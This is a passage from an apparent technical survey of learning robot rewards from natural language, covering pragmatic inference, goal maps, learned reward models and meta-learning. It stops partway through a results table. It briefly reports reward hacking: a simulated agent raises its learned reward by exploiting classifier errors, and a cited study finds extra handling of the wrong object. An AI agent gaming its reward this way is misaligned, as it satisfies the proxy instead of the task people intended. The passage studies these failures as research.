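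Lin and colleagues tested their formula on a flight-booking game. They paired crowdworkers, gave one of them a hidden reward with eight weights for features such as price and airline, and showed both players three flights. The player with the reward described the flight they wanted. In later rounds, with new flights, the partner could guess or ask for another description, and both players lost points for a wrong guess. The 813 games produced 2,568 utterances, and the test set was the utterances from the 91 highest-scoring games. After each utterance, the model estimated the weights and used them to choose the best flight in 1,000 new sets of three.

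The full model, with $\alpha = 0.5$, chose correctly 59.1% of the time. A version that learned only from the flight the speaker meant scored 52.8%, and one that learned only from the words as a description scored 57.8%. Guessing would give 33%, and knowing three of the eight weights exactly and nothing about the rest would give 60.2%. Most of the benefit came from treating the words as a description, and adding the implied choice raised accuracy by only 1.3 points. The choice became more useful as a game went on, because speakers kept mentioning the same strong preferences while each chosen flight gave some information about every feature. The test games were the ones in which pairs had communicated best, so ordinary conversation would probably be harder.

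### Instructions for now, descriptions for later

A fixed $\alpha$ treats all speakers as equally far-sighted. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, worked out when a helpful speaker should look ahead. In their model the listener will make $H$ choices, of which the speaker can see only the first, and an utterance is worth

$$U = \frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{present}} + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{H}\Big)\,U_{\text{future}}.$$

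The two terms are the listener's expected reward on the visible choice and on an average unseen one. An instruction names an action, so it is ideal when $H = 1$ but useless if that action isn't available next time. A description gives the value of one feature, so it helps with any choice involving that feature. In simulations, instructions were better for short horizons and descriptions for longer ones. By the same logic, an instructor who will watch every delivery can just say "Go round", but one who is leaving for a week should explain about the stains.

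In the accompanying experiment, people played guides advising tourists on which mushrooms to pick. Each tourist visited one patch that the guide could see and then zero, one or three that the guide couldn't. The 99 participants (of 119) who passed attention checks chose 2,772 utterances from menus of instructions and descriptions. Nearly all (96) used both kinds, favouring instructions when the tourist visited only the visible patch and descriptions otherwise.

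Pragmatic listeners learned more from these utterances than a literal one, mainly because they could get information about the reward from instructions. A listener that had to infer the speaker's horizon earned an average of 0.94 per future choice, slightly more than the 0.93 earned by one that knew the true horizon. Sumers and colleagues attribute this small difference to participants not quite following the theory. Listeners that assumed a fixed horizon did worse than the one that inferred it. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022) warns that a wrong assumption about the horizon can harm reward inference.

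The shape-collecting game included free text, which is harder to interpret than menu choices. Sumers and colleagues recruited another 148 people to teach three artificial learners in that game. A learner that used only the sentiment equation achieved 34.7% of the highest possible score, and a neural network trained on the earlier games achieved 35.0%. Adding two rules about conversation to the equation raised the score to 42.8%, close to the 44.3% of human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their scores. The first rule treats a bare mention such as "pink circles" as praise, and the second reduces the weight of features that the teacher doesn't mention.

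Those rules suit a game in which teachers point out what to collect. In the living room, a robot following the first rule would take a shout of "The rug!" as encouragement. The neural network also performed poorly on descriptions of bad things, which were rare in its training data. Instructors will often use such descriptions to set constraints.

### Language models that fill in the gaps

Recent methods use a large language model to infer directly what a person probably meant by an instruction, because nobody has data on how often speakers with each possible reward would say each possible sentence. These methods also use demonstrations to supply what the instruction leaves out.

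*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) applies this to a robot arm that hands over a coffee mug near a table, a laptop and a person. Someone demonstrates a path and says only "Stay away." A language model, GPT-5, receives the instruction, the demonstrated path and the shortest path between the same two points. If the demonstration bends away from the laptop, GPT-5 completes the instruction as "Stay away from the laptop." A second model, GPT-4o, then marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant ($m_j = 1$) and which are irrelevant ($m_j = 0$).

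These marks, called a mask, guide the training of a neural network that computes the reward $r(s \mid u)$ of a state given the instruction. The network has to explain the demonstrations, as in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, and it also pays a penalty

$$L_{\text{mask}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{s}\sum_{j} (1 - m_j)\,\big|\,r(s^{(j)} \mid u) - r(s \mid u)\,\big|\Big],$$

where $s^{(j)}$ is the state $s$ with random noise added to its $j$-th number. The penalty is high if the reward changes when an irrelevant number changes, so the network learns to ignore, say, where the table is. Simply deleting the irrelevant numbers worked less well, since one mistake in the mask then removes information for good.

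In simulation, a reward network that received the instruction but no mask needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match the masked one. On a real robot arm, with 1,200 demonstrations from two experts, masking narrowed the gap in quality between the chosen paths and the best available path by 45%. Perfect masks narrowed it by 59%, so errors in the masks made the chosen paths worse.

Hwang and colleagues made the vague instructions by cutting six simple preferences down to phrases such as "Stay away" or "Table". GPT-5 recovered the intended instruction 76.4% of the time. Completing the instructions raised the share of marked numbers that were relevant from 53% to 71%, but the share of relevant numbers that were marked fell slightly, from 91% to 88%, compared with 100% for clear instructions. The second share matters more for a constraint, because a robot that has learned to ignore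 the laptop's position cannot avoid the laptop. The simulated preferences also gave "stay away" a weight of −1, the same size as any other preference, so even a perfectly learned reward would let the robot pass close to the laptop for a large enough gain.

An instructor who sees the robot make a mistake can also correct it in words. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, which uses such corrections to edit the list of features in a weighted-sum reward. Suppose the arm is carrying coffee and the person types "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" GPT-4o first checks whether the current features cover the complaint. If they don't, it adds distance to the laptop as a feature and writes the code to compute it. It then looks for a broader intention and may widen "laptop" to "electronics". Finally, it removes features that no longer seem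 relevant, such as distance to a bowl. The robot learns the weights from demonstrations.

Seven small navigation tests each required a different combination of these edits. On a scale from 0 for the worst path to 1 for the best, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00. On the test that needed all three edits, it scored 0.99, compared with 0.69 for a method that can only add features and 0.78 for a single prompt asking the language model to rewrite the whole list. In another test, 12 participants typed corrections while watching a simulated arm. They rated FLEX above two alternatives at understanding what they meant, but the experimenters had assigned the preferences they were to convey and showed them the ideal path at each stage.

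When FLEX widens a feature, it infers a reason for the correction that may be wrong. Widening "laptop" to "electronics" makes sense if the concern is spilled coffee, but FLEX could also widen "rug" to cover the kitchen mat, which the instructor may be happy for the robot to use. The paper acknowledges that the language model's common sense fails for personal or unusual preferences. FLEX also doesn't use the instruction's wording to determine how much a feature matters, so "stay even further away from the laptop" has no direct effect on the weights. *QuickLAP* (2025) adjusts the weights using both words and physical corrections. In a driving simulator, it reduced the error in the learned reward by over 70% compared with methods that used physical corrections alone or combined the two by simple rules.

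A robot can also ask for the instruction it needs, as in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), where the robot names the feature it is unsure about before requesting another demonstration. The instructor then doesn't have to work out from the robot's behaviour what it failed to learn.

### Learning from a running evaluation

Ratings provide what the sparse reward lacks, a number at every step. In Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, a person watches the agent and moves the mouse up and down a scale to show how well it is doing. The system shifts each rating back by one or two seconds to allow for reaction time and adds it to the environment reward:

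$$r_t = r_t^{\text{human}} + r_t^{\text{env}}.$$

A neural network $\hat{H}(s,a)$ learns to predict a person's rating of action $a$ in state $s$. After ten minutes the person stops rating, and the network supplies the ratings for another ten minutes.

Zhang and colleagues recruited 50 people with no experience of the tasks to train agents by rating their behavior. In two maze games, finding a treasure and catching a moving opponent, the agents' success rate was up to 30% higher with the ratings than with the environment reward alone. In a bowling game, the ratings made little difference. People who did better on tests of skills such as mental rotation tended to train better agents, which suggests that the quality of this reward depends on the trainer.

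The ratings are added to the environment reward but are not potential-based, so they may change which policy is best. A person who rates every approach to the treasure highly but forgets to mark down the retreats recreates the bonus that made the corridor robot pace. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the same action in the same state always deserves the same rating, although they note that people's standards often change during training. An instructor might applaud any step towards the kitchen on the first day and expect a full delivery by the third. Neither the ratings nor the network trained to imitate them includes reasons, and Zhang and colleagues leave explaining how the network judges behaviour to future work.

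### When instructor and learner divide the world differently

All these methods can fail if the instructor and the learner have different concepts. The pragmatic calculation above assumed that "rug" means the same thing to the instructor and the robot, and the mushroom study assumed that speaker and listener agreed on the meaning of every utterance.

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, study a related mismatch, between the world and a person's simplified picture of it. Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery in a courtyard. She could reach it through an unlocked building, but she takes all the buildings to be locked, so she goes to a fast-food restaurant. An observer who assumes that she knows about the unlocked building will conclude that she prefers fast food. To avoid this, the observer has to infer her reward $R$ and her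 picture of the world $\tilde{T}$ together from her path $\zeta$ (here a path, not a sentiment):

$$P(R, \tilde{T} \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R, \tilde{T})\,P(R, \tilde{T}).$$

They also show that an observer who ignores $\tilde{T}$ can lose at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the largest reward times a measure of the mismatch, which is 2 when a person mistakes an open passage for a wall. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between −1 and 1, this limit is 180, but the returns of two policies can never differ by more than 20, so the experiments are better evidence of the problem than the formula is.

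Rane and colleagues showed 100 people the paths of four simulated walkers, each through three small mazes. The mazes contained blocks with passable notches, but two of the walkers treated the notches as solid. Participants judged whether each walker had noticed the notches and which of two goals it preferred. For three walkers, at least 98% identified the preferred goal. The fourth walker treated the notches as solid and preferred a goal that was usually reachable only through one, so it went to the other goal in two of the three mazes. Still, 70% of participants identified its preferred goal. A standard inverse reinforcement learning model confidently inferred the wrong goal, while a model that jointly inferred the reward and how the walker saw the maze inferred the right one.

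The tutorial helped participants by telling them that walkers might overlook the notches. A robot in someone's home would first have to think of that possibility itself. Words can also be harder to interpret in this respect than the paths in the study. If the instructor counts the kitchen mat as a rug and the robot does not, the robot can't detect the disagreement from "Keep off the rug", because the instructor would say the same thing whether or not they counted the mat as a rug. The robot could find out by asking, or by noticing that the instructor always steps around the mat.

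## Goal maps: scoring states by how well they fit an instruction

If the instructor counts the kitchen mat as a rug and the robot doesn't, a floor plan could expose the disagreement, provided the robot coloured in the places it took "the rug" to mean. A goal map produces this kind of picture for the goal of an instruction. It is a learned function that takes an instruction $u$ and an observation $o$, such as a camera image, and gives every place or state $x$ a score

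$$g(x \mid u, o)$$

for how well $x$ fits the instructed goal. If the scores of all places add up to 1, the map is a probability distribution over where the goal is.

### How a goal map differs from similar functions

A corridor has five cells, and a plant hangs over cell 5. The instruction is "Stop just left of the plant." Entering cell 4 earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The attention and goal scores below are invented.

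| Function | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention map | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| Goal map | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Success classifier | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Value function | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An attention map marks the parts of the observation that a network relies on when it processes the words. Here it is highest at the plant, where the robot should not stop. A success classifier labels one state, normally the robot's current one, as a success or failure. Applying it to every state would produce a coarse goal map. A value function measures how much reward the agent can still earn, so it depends on distances and obstacles. If someone blocks the corridor between cells 2 and 3, the values of cells 1 and 2 drop to 0, but the goal map stays the same. This is the main reason to hope that a goal map learned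 in one building will work in another.

### Building a map from an instruction

Blukis, Brukhim and colleagues (2018), in *Following High-level Navigation Instructions on a Simulated Quadcopter with Imitation Learning*, built a goal map into a neural network that flies a simulated drone. Every instruction named a landmark and one side of it, as in "go to the right side of the rock". The network works in five steps:

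1. It turns the instruction into a vector $\phi_u$, a list of numbers.
2. It turns the camera image into a coarse grid of feature vectors, each with 32 numbers that describe one part of the image.
3. It uses the drone's position and the geometry of the camera to assign each feature vector $F(x)$ to the spot $x$ on the ground that it depicts. For spots in view, it updates a stored map by $S_{\text{new}}(x) = (1-\lambda)\,S_{\text{old}}(x) + \lambda F(x)$. Other spots keep their old values, so the drone has a record of landmarks it no longer sees.
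4. It computes a filter from the instruction, $w_u = W\phi_u + b$, and applies it to every spot. With one output per spot, this gives $R(x) = w_u \cdot S(x)$, the relevance map, which highlights the landmark in the instruction.
5. It rotates the relevance map to the drone's point of view, because "right" depends on where the drone is looking from. It then applies a second filter computed from the instruction, which covers neighbouring spots up to four cells away. The result is the goal map.

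Suppose there were only two features, "rock-like" and "tree-like", with values (0.9, 0.1) at a rock and (0.1, 0.8) at a tree. If the word "rock" produces the weights (1, −1), the rock gets a relevance of 0.8 and the tree gets −0.7. A filter for "right side" could give each spot the relevance of the spot to its left, so the spot to the right of the rock scores 0.8. The network learns the real features, so they have no such names.

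The last part of the network turns the two maps and the instruction into flight commands. Blukis and colleagues trained the whole network to imitate an expert, so they did not use the map as a reward. The drone stopped on the correct side of the correct landmark in 83.5% of tests, compared with 28.7% for a network with a memory but no map of the ground, and 87.9% for the expert. Part of the difference between the two networks came from extra training labels for the goal position, which the network without a map lacked. Without those labels, the drone scored 69.9%.

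Learning readable maps also required labels for which landmarks the instruction mentioned. When Blukis and colleagues removed these labels, success in development tests fell from 79% to 6%. Such labels are easy to obtain in a simulator but hard to obtain in a real house.

In *Mapping Instructions to Actions in 3D Environments with Visual Goal Prediction*, Misra, Bennett and colleagues (2018) used human-written instructions and needed only demonstrations for training. Their network, LingUNet, compresses a panoramic image in several stages, filters each stage with a kernel computed from the instruction, and expands the result back into an image. It gives each position in the panorama a probability of being the goal, with one extra option for a goal that is out of sight. A separate network then moves the agent to the most probable position.

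In an outdoor navigation task, the predicted goal was close enough to the true one only 35.8% of the time. When given the true goal, the agent completed 94.6% of the tasks instead of 35.7%, so nearly all the failures came from wrong goal predictions. Some of these instructions were ambiguous, and people completed only 63% of a sample.

The movement network receives the goal but not the instruction, so it cannot follow instructions about the route. For example, the goal map for the mug task is the same whether or not the instructor adds "Keep off the rug." In a sample of 200 navigation instructions, 94 constrained the route.

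### From a map to a reward

Suppose the mug robot's goal map gives 0.2 to the doorway and 0.95 to the spot beside the instructor. There are three common ways to turn these scores into rewards.

A threshold of, say, 0.5 gives a reward of 1 where the score is above it and 0 elsewhere. Small errors in the map then do no harm, but the reward is sparse again.

Using the score itself as the reward at every step gives a dense reward, but it can favor never finishing the task. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot that waits in the doorway forever gets a return of $0.2/(1-0.9) = 2$, while one that steps up to the instructor to deliver the mug earns 0.95 once and ends the episode.

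Using the score as a potential alongside the environment reward closes the loophole, because potential-based shaping does not change which policies are best. But a potential cannot replace the environment reward, because on its own it gives every policy the same return.

### Learning the reward from demonstrations

Between 2018 and 2021, researchers tried several ways to train a reward that depends on an instruction. Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019) used inverse reinforcement learning in *From Language to Goals*. Like MacGlashan and colleagues, they expected a reward to transfer to new places better than a policy, since a reward for "go to the fruit bowl" only has to detect a fruit bowl.

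Their method, LC-RL, trains one network $r_\theta$ on demonstrations of many tasks. It takes the command, the action and the view in four directions, with every pixel labelled by object type, and returns a number. Each update moves the parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\sum_{s,a}\big(\rho_D(s,a) - \rho_\theta(s,a)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\, r_\theta(o(s), a, u).$$

Here $\rho_D$ is how often each state-action pair occurs in the demonstrations, and $\rho_\theta$ is how often it occurs under the best policy for the current reward. The update raises the reward where $\rho_D$ is higher and lowers it where $\rho_\theta$ is higher. Finding the best policy requires full knowledge of the training houses, but the finished reward can be applied in an unknown house.

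Fu and colleagues tested LC-RL on 1,413 simulated tasks in 76 house layouts. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Method | Training tasks | New tasks, same houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the best policy | 40.3 | 19.6 | 8.5 |
| LC-RL | 66.9 | 51.9 | 36.4 |
| Network trained on the true rewards | 86.1 | 74.1 | 65.7 |

The learned reward transferred much better than the copied policy, but the comparison favours the reward because Fu and colleagues computed the best policy for each reward exactly, using complete knowledge of the new house, whereas the copied policy had to act on what it saw. An agent that learned by trial and error from the LC-RL reward succeeded in only 8.0% of tasks in new houses, about as often as the copied policy. Shaping with the optimal value function raised this to 14.9%, but computing that function also requires knowing the house.

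The network trained on true rewards had the same difficulty, scoring 9.2% without shaping and 57.5% with it. Fu and colleagues suggest that the LC-RL rewards contain small random variations. These don't affect an exact planner, which finds the large reward at the goal, but they can mislead an agent that has not found it yet. LC-RL therefore removed the need to write a reward but did not solve the exploration problem.

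### Learning the reward from finished examples

A reward can be learned from examples of finished tasks, without demonstrations of how to do them. Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) did this in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, using examples such as pictures of red blocks in a line. In their method, AGILE, a discriminator network trains alongside the agent and learns to tell these examples from the states the agent visits. Its output $D(u,s)$ is the estimated probability that state $s$ fulfils instruction $u$, and the agent receives a reward of 1 when this exceeds 0.5.

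This arrangement breaks down as the agent improves. The discriminator treats every visited state as a failure, including those where the agent has succeeded. With equal numbers of examples and visited states, the best possible discriminator gives

$$D^*(u,s) = \frac{p_+(s)}{p_+(s) + p_-(s)},$$

where $p_+(s)$ is the share of the examples that show state $s$ and $p_-(s)$ is its share of the visited states. Suppose a skilled agent always builds its line in the same corner. That line might make up 1% of the examples but 50% of the visited states, so $D^* = 0.01/0.51 \approx 0.02$, and the agent earns nothing for a correct line.

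To fix this, Bahdanau and colleagues ranked the visited states by $D$, discarded the top 75% because they might be successes, and used only the rest as failures. When they discarded too few, performance deteriorated after 100 to 200 million steps. Discarding too many would remove the near misses, which the discriminator learns most from, so the right share to discard depends on the task.

In a small grid world with 990 possible instructions about the positions of blocks, the agent succeeded 99.5% of the time. An agent trained on the true reward, with an additional prediction task to help it, reached 99.9%. AGILE did equally well on instructions that Bahdanau and colleagues had held back from training. But it needed more than 100,000 examples for its best performance, and with 8,000 it reached only 60%. (Meta-learning, which trains on many tasks so that a new one needs few examples, aims to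 reduce this cost.)

AGILE also provides a test of transfer in which the agent learns from the reward. After training the agent, Bahdanau and colleagues made red squares immovable, and its success rate on instructions involving them fell from 98% to 52%. Further training with the unchanged reward raised the rate to 69.3%, so the reward was still useful in the altered world, though success remained well below its original level.

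In a harder task, the agent had to build shapes that could appear in many positions and orientations. People judged 200 results and found 58% correct. The rate was 92% with four blocks and 24% with eight.

### Adding language to a sparse reward

LC-RL and AGILE replace the environment reward. Other methods keep it and use language to help the agent find it sooner.

*Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Goyal, Niekum and Mooney, 2019) did this in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Its network, LEARN, receives an instruction and the share of time the agent has spent on each action so far. It estimates the probability $p_R$ that they match, and the potential is $p_R - (1 - p_R)$. For example, with the instruction "Jump over the skull while going to the left", the potential should rise as the agent jumps and moves left more often. LEARN scores actions without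 looking at the screen, so it is not a goal map and cannot use an instruction to avoid the skulls.

Even so, it helped agents complete an average of 1,529 episodes in 500,000 steps across 15 tasks, compared with 903 without language. They learned faster on 11 tasks and more slowly on one.

In *PixL2R*, Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2020) replaced the action counts with video of a simulated robot arm. They trained a network on complete and partial videos paired with right and wrong descriptions. If a video shows the first $l$ of $L$ frames, the target score is $l/L$ for a right description and $-l/L$ for a wrong one, so mistakes about short clips add little to the loss. They again used the score as a potential. Adding it to a sparse reward improved learning, and adding it to a hand-written dense reward raised the average number of successes from 79.4 to 126.9. These results cover only the 16 of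 39 test scenes in which the dense reward had already outperformed the sparse one, so they exclude tasks that were very easy or very hard.

The descriptions were also simple. A version that ignored word order did at least as well, with 138.3 successes, but it could not distinguish "put the mug on the book" from "put the book on the mug".

In *ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021), the agent earns a bonus for completing simpler instructions on the way to a complex one. One classifier detects when the agent has completed a simple instruction, such as "go to the red ball". Another learns which simple instructions matter for the complex one by keeping those that the agent completed in every successful attempt. If the agent went to the red ball and a green key in one successful attempt at "put the red ball next to the blue box", and to the red ball and a grey door in the next, only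 "go to the red ball" remains.

The agent can earn each bonus once per episode. If it completes the whole task, ELLA subtracts the bonuses at the end, adjusted for discounting. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a bonus of 0.1 at step 2 leads to a deduction of $0.1/0.9^3 \approx 0.137$ at step 5, and both equal 0.081 when discounted to the start of the episode. Failed attempts keep their bonuses, which gives an agent early in training something to learn from, but the bonuses must be small enough that failing never earns more than the best policy does.

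ELLA sped up learning on most of six grid-world tasks. It made no difference where the simple instructions were almost as hard as the complex ones. It made little difference where there were over 1.5 million possible instructions, because the agent rarely saw the same one twice. Mirchandani and colleagues used 15,000 labelled pairs for each type of simple instruction.

### Vision-language reward models

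All these methods learned their language from a narrow set of tasks. Most current methods instead start from a vision-language model, a large network already trained on images and text. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 reward methods for robots that use such pretrained models. Some judge whether the task is done, and others estimate how far along it is, which of two attempts is better, or how much reward is still to come.

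Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, use CLIP, a model that turns images and sentences into vectors so that matching pairs point in similar directions. For an image $s$, a starting image $s_0$ and a goal text $u$, the potential is

$$\Phi(s) = 0.7\,\text{sim}(s, u) - 0.3\,\text{sim}(s, s_0),$$

where sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The potential is higher when the scene resembles the description and lower when it still resembles the start. The goal text describes a result, such as "The cabinet drawer is fully open".

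Zhang and colleagues checked the potential on four images from each of six successful attempts, taken at the start, at the end and at two points between. The reward was clearly positive for 13 of the 18 moves from one image to the next, but the potential rose throughout in only two attempts. The potential worked well for a drawer and poorly for a peg about seven pixels wide. In training, the method helped a four-legged robot reach a target more often. The full reward also includes a bonus at every time step that grows with the potential, so the guarantee for potential-based shaping does not apply.

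Other researchers train the model further on robot data. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo et al., 2025) uses a small set of demonstrations to learn a reward that also works for new instructions. In simulation, robots adapting to new tasks did twice as well as with earlier methods, and a real two-armed robot performed five times as well as before the extra training.

In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a vision-language model on videos from 24 sources. One estimates progress in steps of 0.1, one classifies the task as complete or incomplete, and one compares two moments. To label progress without doing it by hand, they took eleven evenly spaced frames from each video and gave each frame the share of time elapsed as its label.

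The progress estimates were poor by this standard. They matched the label exactly 13.9% of the time and were within 0.2 of it 50.6% of the time, with an average error of 0.30. If the test frames were also evenly spaced, answering 0.5 every time would be within 0.2 for 45% of them and have an average error of only 0.27. The estimates were still useful as rewards. In simulation, all three versions improved on a policy trained by imitation, and the progress version helped most. It also improved performance on four real tasks. A robot can't learn from a constant reward, but it can learn from a very noisy one if the reward tends to rise as the robot gets closer to the goal.

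Labels based on time also teach the model that later means better. Liang and colleagues tested 27 reward models for this problem on 1,117 videos of real robots, including some that move without achieving anything, put an object in the wrong place, or complete a step and then undo it. The best models ranked whole attempts well enough to select good ones. But their step-by-step scores followed the course of the attempt more closely than the state of the task, and none of the models' outputs indicated when the camera had missed the decisive moment. These errors matter most in reinforcement learning, where the agent searches for behaviour that scores highly. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on a fixed learned reward increased both successes and the number of times the robot handled the wrong object.

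*RoboReward* (2026) tests a simpler ability, grading a finished attempt from 1 to 5. Of the 22 models tested, the most accurate overall was one trained for this task, which beat much larger general models. General models have improved since then, and careful prompting may now be enough. *D&A* (2026) has a vision-language model write a definition of success before it scores a video, which makes it less likely to report progress in failed attempts. Without further training, this method matched or beat models trained specifically to give rewards.

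### What a person can inspect

| Method | What it scores | What a person can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Drone network | Spots on the ground | Heat maps of landmarks and goals |
| LingUNet | Positions in a panorama | A heat map over the image |
| LC-RL | A view and an action | A heat map, if the layout is known |
| AGILE | A state | Only a yes or no |
| LEARN | Counts of actions | Which actions raise the reward |
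| PixL2R | A video so far | How much each word affects the score |
| ELLA | Completed instructions | A list of rewarded steps in words |
| Reward-Zero | An image | A progress curve |
| Large Reward Models | One or two images | A progress curve, or a short written comparison |
| RoboReward | A finished attempt | Only a grade |
| D&A | A video | A progress curve and a definition of success |

Heat maps help show where a mistake came from. In one failed flight, the drone's relevance map highlighted two fir trees because the instruction fitted both. In another, it highlighted several objects for the word "box", and the goal map then marked the correct side of each one. The first failure came from the instruction and the second from the network's object recognition, though the two flights might have looked similar to an observer. With LingUNet, a user can check the goal before the agent moves.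 However, heat maps need a space to draw on, and they are less useful when success depends on the angle of a gripper or the order of events.

The display for LEARN also revealed a mistake. For "climb down the ladder", the reward tended to rise only with the action "down", as it should. For "Jump once then down", the reward had almost no relation to jumping but rose when the agent moved left. This was the task where LEARN slowed learning. The word scores for PixL2R are less informative. In "turn on the faucet", every word except "the" had a strong effect, but the scores don't show what the network responded to in the video.

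A progress curve shows when the score rose but not why. A viewer can compare it with the video, but on a successful attempt, a curve that only tracks elapsed time also looks convincing. Written reasons would help, but they aren't always available. Wu and colleagues trained their progress model to write its reasoning before its score, although in use it returns only the score.

The instructor can check a written definition of success before training starts. If the definition for the mug task were "The mug is in the person's hand", the instructor could see that it omits the rug. Even with a complete definition, the score could still be wrong if the model fails to detect in the video that the robot's wheel touched the rug.

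## Learning goal maps and rewards across many tasks

The learned rewards described so far needed a lot of data. AGILE used more than 100,000 examples of finished tasks, and no instructor will supply that many for every new task. With meta-learning, most of the data is needed earlier, while the robot practises on many related tasks and learns how to infer a goal quickly. Five pictures or a few demonstrations may then be enough for a new task.

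Researchers did most of this work between 2018 and 2022. Most current reward models get their prior experience from pretraining on images and text rather than from earlier tasks. The older experiments are still useful because several compare rewards learned with and without the earlier tasks.

### Two loops

Let the reward $r_\psi$ have parameters $\psi$ and the policy $\pi_\theta$ have parameters $\theta$. The inner loop trains the policy on the learned reward:

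$$\theta^*(\psi) = \arg\max_\theta J_\psi(\theta), \qquad J_\psi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_\psi(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The outer loop changes the reward so that the resulting policy does well on a second measure $M$:

$$\psi^* = \arg\max_\psi M\big(\theta^*(\psi)\big).$$

The second measure might be the environment return, or agreement with examples from the instructor. Without it, the outer loop could raise the score by giving the robot more reward for everything it does.

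To see how the reward should change, suppose the inner loop takes one step of size $\alpha$, so that $\theta' = \theta + \alpha\nabla_\theta J_\psi(\theta)$. The reward affects $M$ only through $\theta'$, and the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dM}{d\psi} = \Big(\frac{\partial\theta'}{\partial\psi}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla M(\theta') = \alpha\,\Big(\frac{\partial^2 J_\psi(\theta)}{\partial\theta\,\partial\psi}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla M(\theta').$$

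Suppose a mug robot chooses the detour round the rug with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Its learned reward is $\psi$ for the detour and zero for crossing the rug, so $J_\psi = \psi p$, whose slope in $\theta$ is $\psi p(1-p)$. From $\theta = 0$, where $p = 0.5$, one step with $\alpha = 1$ gives $\theta' = 0.25\psi$. If $M$ is the share of detours, its slope in $\theta'$ is also 0.25 at $\theta' = 0$. The outer gradient at $\psi = 0$ is therefore $0.25 \times 0.25 \approx 0.06$, which is positive, so the outer loop raises the reward for the detour.

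If $M$ is instead the environment return, the detour's return is about 0.13 lower than that of the route across the rug. The gradient becomes $-0.13 \times 0.0625 \approx -0.008$, so the outer loop makes the detour's reward negative. Whether the robot learns to avoid the rug or cross it therefore depends on $M$.

For neural networks, the gradient is computationally demanding. The matrix of second derivatives has a row for each policy parameter and a column for each reward parameter, so a million policy parameters and a thousand reward parameters make a billion entries. Software can multiply by this matrix without storing it. But a single step tests only the short-term effect of a reward, and following many steps requires keeping all of them in memory.

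The alternative is to let the inner loop finish. The gradient $g(\theta,\psi) = \nabla_\theta J_\psi(\theta)$ is then zero at $\theta^*$, and it stays zero if $\psi$ changes slightly and $\theta^*$ moves with it. Differentiating this condition gives

$$\frac{\partial\theta^*}{\partial\psi} = -H^{-1}A, \qquad H = \frac{\partial g}{\partial\theta}, \quad A = \frac{\partial g}{\partial\psi}.$$

This needs no record of the steps, but the formula requires the inverse of $H$, which has a trillion entries when the policy has a million parameters. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) replaces the inverse with a short series of matrix-vector products, so the computation grows only in proportion to the number of parameters. Each change to the reward still requires more policy training, and the robot has to estimate every quantity in the formula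 from a limited number of episodes.

### Learning a goal from a few examples

The problem becomes much cheaper if the loops leave out the policy. The inner loop then fits the reward itself to a few examples from task $i$, starting from shared parameters $\psi$, and the outer loop improves the starting point:

$$\psi_i = \psi - \alpha\nabla L_i^{\text{few}}(\psi), \qquad \min_\psi \sum_i L_i^{\text{test}}(\psi_i).$$

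Each $L_i$ measures the error on examples from task $i$. This general recipe is called model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML.

*Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (Xie, Singh and colleagues, 2018) uses meta-learning to learn a success classifier from five pictures of a finished task. An ordinary classifier trained only on five successes would learn to label everything a success. During the earlier tasks, however, the outer loop also tests each adapted classifier on failures, so the shared initial weights must encode some information about what failure looks like. The reward is the classifier's estimated probability of success if this exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise.

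For a real robot arm that arranged two objects, the training set covered 122 arrangements, each with about 25 successes and 45 failures. After people had collected 5,490 pictures for training, specifying a new arrangement took five more. With objects it had never seen, the arm succeeded considerably more often than when its reward was the similarity between the camera image and the five pictures. In a simulated navigation task, the agent reached the right object in 77.8% of 45 trials, compared with 33% and 44% when the reward was one of two such similarity measures.

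In a third test, an agent had to arrange a simulated string of beads into a shape. The median error was 0.27, about half that of the similarity measures, while an agent trained on the true distance reached 0.16. In most of the tasks that went badly, the agent had raised its learned reward by exploiting mistakes in the classifier. The threshold did not prevent this reward hacking.

Demonstrations show the route a robot should take, which goal maps and pictures of a finished task leave out. *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ratner et al., 2019) applies the two loops to demonstrations in a method called MandRIL. The inner loop adjusts a reward network to a few demonstrations, and the outer loop measures how probable the adapted reward makes other demonstrations of the same task. Training again requires a policy, because each inner step has to find the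 best policy for the current reward, and the outer loop has to differentiate through that calculation.

Xu and colleagues used the simulated houses from the LC-RL experiments, without the commands. After training on 1,004 tasks, the method received five demonstrations of each new task. The table gives success rates in per cent for policies computed exactly from the learned reward. This exact computation requires full knowledge of the house.

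| Method | Fetch, known houses | Go to, known houses | Fetch, new houses | Go to, new houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the demonstrations | 0.4 | 8.2 | 3.7 | 12.0 |
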